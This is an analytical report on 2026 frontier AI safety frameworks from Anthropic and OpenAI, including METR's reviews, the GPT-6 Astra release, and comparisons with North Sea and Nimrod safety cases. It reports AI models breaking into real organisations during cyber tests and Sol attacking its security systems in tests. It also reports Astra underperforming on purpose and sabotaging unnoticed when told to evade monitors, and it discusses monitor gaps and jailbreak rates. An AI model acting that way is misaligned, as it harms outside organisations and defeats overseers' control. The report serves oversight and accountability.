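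Anthropic's other reason is to encourage honest reporting. According to Williams and Freund, the old rules gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Mowshowitz reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, considers it an advantage that a Risk Report cannot block a release. Staff have less reason to soften their findings if they know these will not stop a launch, but for the same reason a frank report may change nothing.

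### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. He also complains that the company has dropped its 2023 commitment to keep itself able to pause. Williams and Freund reply that the escape clause had always made the pledge conditional, and that they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause.

The texts support Mowshowitz on the original promise, which allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. Anthropic widened the exception a year later in a footnote, while the first page still presented the pledge as a commitment. Williams and Freund acknowledge that Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and did not correct it. They report that Karnofsky calls the move away from an implied promise to pause the biggest change in version 3.0.

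Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option because using the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

They still see a drawback to the change. A pause by a leading developer would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to act, while a report in which the company finds the risk too high and then justifies deployment would get much less attention. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports. They list promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its competitors did, such as a minimum budget for safety work or board approval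 before deploying models above a certain capability. Competition does not explain why Anthropic left those out, since neither would have slowed it much relative to competitors.

Anthropic also hopes to influence the industry by example. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic. Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz likes the effect but considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he doubts that copying them is worth a faster race.

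### The roadmap and its first completed goals

The Frontier Safety Roadmap contains goals for security, alignment (training models to have the aims their developers intend), safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these are public goals, not hard commitments, and that it will grade itself against them. It may change the goals but will try not to weaken them merely because it cannot meet them. The company hopes that public deadlines will force different teams to prioritize safety work, as approaching ASL-3 did.

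On 2 April 2026, 37 days after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two goals. It had launched what it calls moonshot research projects to explore unusual ways to protect its systems against the best-equipped attackers. It had also finished a "comprehensive internal report" on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

An outsider could confirm very little of this. Anthropic could meet the first goal by starting the projects, whatever they later achieved. Job advertisements or published research might show that some of this work existed, but not whether it had enough staff to matter. The second goal produced an internal document. An outsider would need to read it to judge whether it was comprehensive, and to see later changes in data retention to know whether it had any effect. Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed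 ones for the ongoing projects, which at least gives a later reviewer more to check.

Other goals are easier to check. Mowshowitz lists a roadmap for policymakers due on 1 July 2026, and anyone can see whether Anthropic publishes it on time. By January 2027 Anthropic wants its own staff to be better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. To check that result, a reviewer would need the internal records of both groups.

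### What a Risk Report contains

A Risk Report covers all the models Anthropic has released, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. For each threat, Anthropic sets out how harm could occur, its evidence on what the models can do and tend to do, its safeguards, and the risk that remains. It then has to explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It also reports roadmap goals it missed and changes in its safeguards. The first report, published in February 2026, is 104 pages long by Mowshowitz's count.

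Internal models matter because they can do damage inside the company before any customer uses them. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier developer that explained its decisions about such models in a structured way.

A report must distinguish absolute risk, the danger Anthropic's models pose, from marginal risk, the danger they add given that competitors' models already exist. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant, even if its own contribution is small. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report and decide how to proceed. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. This extra approval is the closest thing to a gate in version 3, but Anthropic decides through its own analysis whether it is required.

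The reports are not tied to model releases. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of how the risks have changed. For a riskier internal model, it has 30 days to do so after deciding that the model qualifies. Mowshowitz mainly objects that none of this has to happen before a release.

Anthropic may redact a published report to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, or to comply with the law. Under version 3.0, all regular-clearance staff would see the full text and could object if the public version hid too much. Since version 3.4, Anthropic has had to show the full text to only 200 employees, while other regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the need to contain very sensitive information as reasons for the change. In the same update, it agreed to disclose every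 redaction in the public version, which helps readers see where text is missing.

### External review and METR's months inside Anthropic

Anthropic must commission a full external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Company officials, the board or the Trust decide whether a report meets the second condition. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend on AI companies for all their income. They receive an almost unredacted report, have 30 days to comment, and can publish their criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. Since version 3.2, from April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand a review in other cases, and it must approve the reviewers.

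METR reviewed two parts of the August 2026 Risk Report on different terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers the part on misaligned AI, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even so, the policy's rules for a full review would not allow such a veto.

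METR had much more evidence for the part on automated research. It worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. This resembles embedded evaluation, but in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish says the project is separate from the embedded evaluators the company promised in September and began well before them.

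METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR also estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the figure was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI. It was very unsure of that number but confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

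METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR could include models that the company had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which finished training between July and October. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the newest model, because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not add up to the same gain for a company.

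Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and a list of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would make the risk worse. That fear is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR, which saw Anthropic's evidence, instead of Anthropic itself. This is an improvement, since METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic on whether its models had crossed a threshold.

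### A threshold that moved as models approached it

The disagreement matters because the policy's strictest duties, including full external review, depend on the threshold for automated research. Version 3.0 kept the old AI R&D-5 test of two years of progress in one year. In April Anthropic clarified that this meant twice the progress in capabilities, not twice the productivity of its researchers.

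In version 3.4, a model can reach the threshold in either of two ways. The first is that it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The second way also requires that automation is plausibly a substantial cause of the progress and that the trend is likely to accelerate further.

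Anthropic explained that a constant overall rate of progress would not meet this test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which each model speeds up the creation of the next, and it admits that this has been hard to define. The explanation makes sense, but Anthropic rewrote the threshold a week before the date of the models that METR later thought might have crossed a warning line. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the new definition is better or just more convenient for Anthropic.

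METR's figures do not settle whether the second test is met. The estimate of 1.9 is just below 2, and its confidence interval extends well above and below it. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger, and that the index favours tasks that are easy to verify. But its estimate of AI's share is strong evidence that the condition on causes is met. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

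Anthropic therefore still has an incentive to avoid declaring that a threshold has been crossed. A declaration would no longer force it to pause in a close race, but it could trigger a full external review and, if the company had a clear lead, a duty to delay.

### Incidents, pauses and a delayed training run

Anthropic's most serious known incidents of 2026 fell outside all four thresholds. On 30 July, the company disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Mythos 5 had created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations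 and had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Version 3 has no threshold for cyberattacks, so Anthropic chose these pauses itself. They are evidence that a company can stop some work without a pledge to do so. But they came after the harm, and a threshold is meant to ensure that protections are ready beforehand.

Anthropic presented its next delay as a precaution. Amodei wrote on 30 November that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, "by at least six weeks, from November to January". He called the delay very substantial in a race where American developers are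 rarely more than a few months apart, and said that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he was prepared to extend the delay and that he also announced a 14-day wait before using each leading model to improve its successors.

Anthropic had already told investors about the delay. In its share prospectus of 26 October, quoted by the technology blog techtrenches.dev, the company said it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to better protect its weights against theft. The statement appeared among the risk factors, with a warning that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

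The blog objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement.

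The prospectus is better evidence than the essay because a false statement to investors can bring legal penalties. For this reason, even techtrenches.dev accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. But securities law would only punish a false account of a delay. It would not require Anthropic to continue one. Anthropic also did not publish the standard of alignment and security it wants to reach, so an outsider could not tell whether it had met that standard by January or lowered it.

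It is also hard to tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. The company released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November and listed its shares ten days later. The shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the essay came out, but an index provider was adding them to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy. Amodei had earlier said that a longer delay, holding Mythos back from February to June, had probably given up much of a lead of several months.

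An embedded evaluator could check a delay like this by comparing dated training plans with records of the company's computer use. METR had seen data on training and computing power, but its stay ended on 29 October, before the month when pretraining was originally due to begin.

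## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the release of GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks when its models broke into three organisations in 2026. That summer, OpenAI concluded that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical, the highest threshold for cyberattacks in OpenAI's own policy. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after first warning that it might be that capable.

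### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) was the policy in force at the time. It covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three categories of capability and sets two thresholds for each.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Meaningfully helps people with basic technical training to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering of a biological threat without human help |
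| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

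OpenAI rates a model High if it makes an existing danger worse, and Critical if it creates a danger with no ready precedent. OpenAI must secure a High model during development, and may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model requires such safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, because a model that can break into well-defended systems could do so from inside the laboratory.

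For all three Critical thresholds, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself and needs nobody else's approval, which weakens the promise. In April 2025 it had not yet written one, explaining that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had any. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the document "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

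Before a launch, OpenAI staff run automated tests, having set in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which weighs all the evidence rather than relying on a single score and can ask for deeper study. If a model has reached a threshold, staff also write a report on how it could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains.

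The group then makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision and can act without the group. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The framework therefore includes an approval step, but the people who want to launch a model control most of it.

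### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The first version, from December 2023, had a simpler rule based on four levels of risk, from low to critical. It covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) reports that OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score with safeguards in place was medium or below. OpenAI could continue developing a model only if that score was high or below.

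In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the two lower risk levels from its framework and stopped scoring models with their safeguards on. It now tests a version of the model that refuses almost nothing, to see what a determined attacker could get from it, and judges the safeguards separately. Neither the 2023 framework nor the 2025 one forbids the release of a model with Critical abilities, but the 2023 framework required safeguards to lower such a model's score by two levels before release.

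The older rule may have been easier to satisfy, though it looks stricter, because a model trained to refuse hacking requests will do badly on a hacking test even if a skilled user could get round the refusals. OpenAI had good reason to call this method flawed. However, the change replaced a required score with a judgement about whether safeguards are sufficient, which is harder for outsiders to check. Mowshowitz had already warned in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a review of the first version, that the framework relied on the company honouring its spirit. He also thought the Critical thresholds were too high.

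OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). The company argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and mostly needed society-wide solutions. It moved nuclear and radiological threats, along with a model's ability to copy itself and survive, to a list of research topics without High or Critical thresholds.

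Manipulation reappeared in May 2026 in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law. The document's top tier for cyberattacks has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold. Under this document, which OpenAI designates as its framework under California's law, the company will not deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level. The promise to halt development at Critical is in the voluntary Preparedness Framework.

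### The clause on competitors

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

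These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which applied even if a competitor was only about to pass a threshold and did not require Anthropic to remain more careful than that competitor. Still, if a rival releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI's safeguards need to be only slightly better to meet the last condition. The condition on overall risk offers limited protection, because the more harm the rival's model makes possible, the less OpenAI's model appears to add.

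Competitors can also affect a decision without OpenAI invoking the competitor clause. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk already created by other companies' models. The framework does not specifically require OpenAI to publicly acknowledge that part of the assessment. OpenAI did not cite the clause when it explained the release of Astra.

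### From "cannot rule out" to release

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI began tightening security across its research systems.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the weights. OpenAI also said it would have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model.

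OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that teams would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

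OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Automated systems check a model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised behaviour. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even if OpenAI meets these targets, a dangerous action could continue for an hour after it is detected.

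OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra its first Critical model. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

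In further expert-led assessments, Astra built an attack that started when a browser opened a file, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

These results are impressive, but the definition of Critical refers to "many" systems without giving a number, and the expert examples OpenAI described involved a browser and an operating system. OpenAI had earlier described even High capability as including working attacks on well-defended systems through unknown flaws. A company determined to avoid the Critical label could have argued that Astra was only High. OpenAI deserves credit for not doing so, although the label may also have helped advertise the model to security firms.

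The rollout began on 3 September with organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the released version could do defensive work, such as checking code for flaws, but blocked requests to create attacks. Initially, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

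### What the framework required and what OpenAI did

OpenAI had expected to revise the Preparedness Framework before reaching Critical, but it did not. On 18 August it was still promising to "evolve" the document, and on 1 September it judged Astra by the April 2025 definition. At the end of September the company was working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by that date.

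Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on how strictly one reads it. On a strict reading, the company should have stopped all development of Astra until it had a complete Critical standard. It never did, because work that met the August security requirements continued. A more lenient reading treats those requirements as the standard, so only work that didn't meet them had to stop. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish the standard, and the company's posts describe its measures only in outline.

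OpenAI's framework also allowed the company to restart its largest run, which was for future versions of Astra, before formally designating Astra as Critical. The framework requires extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI expects to reach Critical, but it has no rule as clear as the one in Anthropic's 2025 policy, which required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show otherwise.

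To release Astra, OpenAI had to conclude that the model's safeguards were good enough, and it wrote that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release" under the framework. Its two main reasons were that malicious users would struggle to get dangerous help and that Astra was unlikely to attack anything on its own initiative.

Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but refusals alone would not be enough. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the figure shows how much depends on OpenAI's other defences, including classifiers and stricter limits on suspicious accounts.

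On the second point, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. Even 100 independent tests without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 3 percent, and a model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. On 9 September, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to stress that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

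The least reassuring evidence concerns monitoring, which is supposed to catch harmful actions that training has not prevented. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI points out that these results mostly come from tests that instructed the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But weak monitoring is a serious problem even if the model usually behaves well, because monitoring matters most when training has failed.

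### Did the threshold work?

The best evidence that the threshold worked is that OpenAI expanded its monitoring on 7 August, after concluding that Astra might be Critical. It already required monitoring for training and tests that involved tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, and it extended this requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The company also paused work that fell short of the new security requirements and restricted the most dangerous functions at launch.

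The threshold's role in the pause in reinforcement learning is less clear. In August, OpenAI attributed the wider slowdown to both the Hugging Face attack and the possibility that Astra was Critical, but in September it described the two-week pause as a response to the attack. Some of the delay would probably have happened without any threshold.

A company that has prepared well should not have to wait long, so the short delay is not by itself evidence of failure. Anthropic did not have to pause when it activated ASL-3 in 2025.

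A more serious criticism is that the Critical designation did not stop anything. OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Critical is also the highest cyber threshold, so a much more capable successor would face the same requirement for sufficient safeguards. If OpenAI can always decide that its latest safeguards are sufficient, the threshold can change how it releases a model but cannot prevent the release.

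The standards OpenAI set before it saw the test results would be the most useful evidence for deciding between these views. Under the framework, the company identifies how effective each safeguard must be. *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5 percent of jailbreaks but does not give the required percentage. That result would count as passing a real test if OpenAI had decided in advance that 90 percent was enough, but the test could hardly have stopped the launch if the company chose the standard after seeing the result.

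Internal records could also show how much difference the threshold made. If OpenAI had planned to launch Astra in early August and the Safety Advisory Group had rejected that date, this would be strong evidence that the process restrained the company. If OpenAI had always planned to launch in September, the threshold probably caused little delay. OpenAI says that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but *Path to Astra* does not give the original launch date.

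Finally, outsiders could test whether the safeguards were sufficient by spending weeks trying to get Critical-level help from the released version. If they repeatedly succeeded, that would mean OpenAI had released Astra too early, however carefully it had followed its own process. If skilled attackers failed, that would support the release decision, though it would not show that OpenAI would have held the model back if the results had been worse.

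OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which is evidence that it will sometimes give up a launch. But OpenAI had already released one Critical model by then, so the decision is weak evidence about whether the Critical threshold can stop a release.

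## Safety cases in North Sea oil and military aviation

OpenAI decided for itself that Astra's safeguards were good enough, whereas an oil company that wants to start up a platform in British waters must first persuade a regulator by submitting a safety case. Britain introduced this requirement after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988. But safety cases can fail. In March 2005, the Ministry of Defence and its contractor completed a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. Eighteen months later, a Nimrod caught fire in flight, and all 14 people on board died.

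### From Piper Alpha to the 1992 regulations

Piper Alpha was a large oil platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, a small gas leak led to the failure of pipelines under the platform, and the platform collapsed into the sea, according to ETHW's *Piper Alpha Disaster*. An explosion and fire killed 167 people.

Lord Cullen, a judge, led the public inquiry. His November 1990 report sharply criticised both the operator, Occidental, and the Department of Energy's safety inspectors (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). The department oversaw oil production as well as safety, and some people saw this as a conflict of interest, according to Energy Voice. The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations and moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator for large industrial plants on land.

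HSE set up a division solely for offshore safety. Barrell (1992), the division's head, reported in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that it had grown from about 100 staff to 226 in a year and aimed for 400 by 1994. The government promised to raise its annual budget from £13 million to £35 million over four years.

*Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes Cullen's first recommendation, that the law should require a safety case for every offshore installation. Cullen also wanted the regulator to formally accept each case, which went further than the rules for chemical plants on land. Barrell defended the stricter rule on the grounds that plants on land only had to give HSE certain information, whereas offshore operators had to demonstrate that their arrangements were adequate. He argued that it would be inconsistent to require a demonstration and then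 not decide whether it had succeeded.

The 1992 regulations took effect in May 1993. From the end of November 1995, it was illegal to operate an installation without an accepted safety case. The government replaced the regulations in 2005 and again in 2015 but kept this requirement.

### How a platform gets permission to operate

The current rules are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015). For oil and gas, HSE and the responsible government minister act jointly as the regulator. A new production platform goes through these stages:

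| Stage | What the operator must do | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Describe the design early enough to change it | Comment within three months |
| Before operation | Submit a safety case at least six months ahead | Accept the case, ask for changes or prohibit operation |
| Operation | Follow the procedures in the case and keep a copy on the platform | Order the operator to revise the case, and suspend it if the revision is unacceptable |
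| Material change | Submit a revised case, normally three months ahead | Accept or reject the revision before it takes effect |
| At least every five years | Review the whole case and send in a summary | Order an earlier review |

In the safety case, the operator must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the likelihood and consequences, and taken or planned suitable measures. It must also show that its management system is adequate, including for contractors, and that it has arranged audits. An independent verifier examines the safety-critical equipment, and the operator must record any reservations the verifier has about the equipment list or the plan for checking it.

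HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes the written notes that HSE staff sent operators about problems they found when assessing the first safety cases. A Level 1 note meant that HSE could not accept the case until the operator resolved the issue, and a Level 2 note meant that the issue might prevent acceptance. By the end of March 1995, HSE had sent 13 Level 1 notes and 575 Level 2 notes. In a limited sample of cases, about 10 percent of notes led to tangible safety improvements. The rest led operators to clarify their arguments or supply more information.

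Some of the improvements were substantial. One operator replaced the inner mooring lines of a floating platform, and another brought fire protection work forward by up to a year. The most expensive changes cost about £8 million. HSE thought the indirect effect might be at least as large, because operators who expected close scrutiny had a reason to fix problems before submitting a safety case.

HSE also used the accepted cases to plan inspections. Inspectors could check whether an operator was making the improvements it had promised, or whether its emergency arrangements worked.

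By March 1995 HSE had accepted 89 of the 216 cases submitted for existing installations, and no operator had asked for a formal review of a refusal. The power to refuse still mattered. The owner of one drilling rig could not show that the risks to its workers were tolerable, and would not commit to upgrading the rig. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

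### The duty to reduce risk and the limit on it

An operator must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). As Barrell explains, the operator may weigh a risk against the time, trouble and cost of avoiding it. It can reject a safety measure only if these are so disproportionate to the risk that requiring the measure would be unreasonable, and it has to prove this itself.

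Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform has 100 people on board and a new fire wall would cut each person's annual risk of death from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000. Over 20 years, the wall would prevent 100 × (1/2,000 − 1/4,000) × 20 = 0.5 expected deaths. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £1 million. The operator would probably still have to build the wall if it cost £1.5 million, but would not have to if it cost £50 million, which is far out of proportion to the benefit.

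This duty has no upper limit on risk. The owner of a very dangerous old platform could argue that every possible improvement was too expensive. HSE therefore also uses an upper and a lower limit, as Britain's nuclear regulator does. Between them, a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. Risktec, a risk consultancy, gives the usual boundaries as an individual's chance of death per year:

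| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

An operator cannot use cost to justify a risk above the upper limit. A safety case can therefore include a fixed risk threshold as well as an argument that the operator has done enough to reduce risk. HSE set the limit at 1 in 1,000 because this was close to the risk that high-risk groups already faced, so it reflects what people had tolerated before.

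HSE's evaluation covered three old platforms on which the calculated risk of death for someone continuously on board was between 2.2 and 3.9 in 1,000 a year. Even for a worker who spent half the year ashore, the risk would have been above the limit. The planned improvements would lower the risk for someone continuously on board to between 0.5 and 0.8 in 1,000.

The operators and their contractors calculated these figures themselves, and the figures are only as reliable as those calculations. HSE found fundamental flaws in the method used for one rig, and the owner had to redo much of the analysis.

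### Whether the regime reduced accidents

The best available estimate of the regime's effect is a forecast. HSE added up the calculated risks for 13 installations and found that expected deaths would fall by about 70 percent, from 4 a year to 1.19, once operators had finished the planned work. The three old platforms accounted for 82 percent of the reduction. The 13 installations employed about 8 percent of the offshore workforce, and HSE had not tested whether they were typical.

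HSE cautioned that the regulations were probably not the only cause of the reduction. Companies were already modifying the three old platforms, partly for commercial reasons. The industry had also fitted emergency shutdown valves to pipelines under a separate 1989 rule. Of 21 companies surveyed, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten of the other 12 mainly credited the Cullen report. Some companies had probably acted early because they expected the regulations, which makes the causes harder to separate.

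In a survey of offshore workers, 72 percent said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that somebody was managing the risks. This is weak evidence of safety, particularly since more than one in five wrongly thought the regulator, HSE, wrote the safety cases. Complying with the regulations cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, and many managers complained about paperwork.

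*Offshore Safety Management Systems* points out that a few large disasters have a disproportionate effect on North Sea death rates, so accident statistics are weak evidence of whether the reforms worked. Suppose the chance of a disaster like Piper Alpha was 1 in 50 each year before the reforms. If the reforms had achieved nothing, there would still be a 55 percent chance of 30 years without another one. If they had cut the risk by 90 percent, the chance would be 94 percent, only about 1.7 times as high.

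Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that found a lack of evidence for safety cases as a tool of regulatory oversight. The offshore records do show that HSE's questions led operators to fix specific dangers, but not how many deaths this prevented.

### The Nimrod safety case

BAE Systems, a defence company, and a Ministry of Defence team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod MR2, a British military aircraft that had been flying for about 30 years. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* identifies another company, QinetiQ, as the independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

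On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent review, which reported in October 2009. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the review found that design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 had all played a crucial part, and that earlier incidents should have served as a warning.

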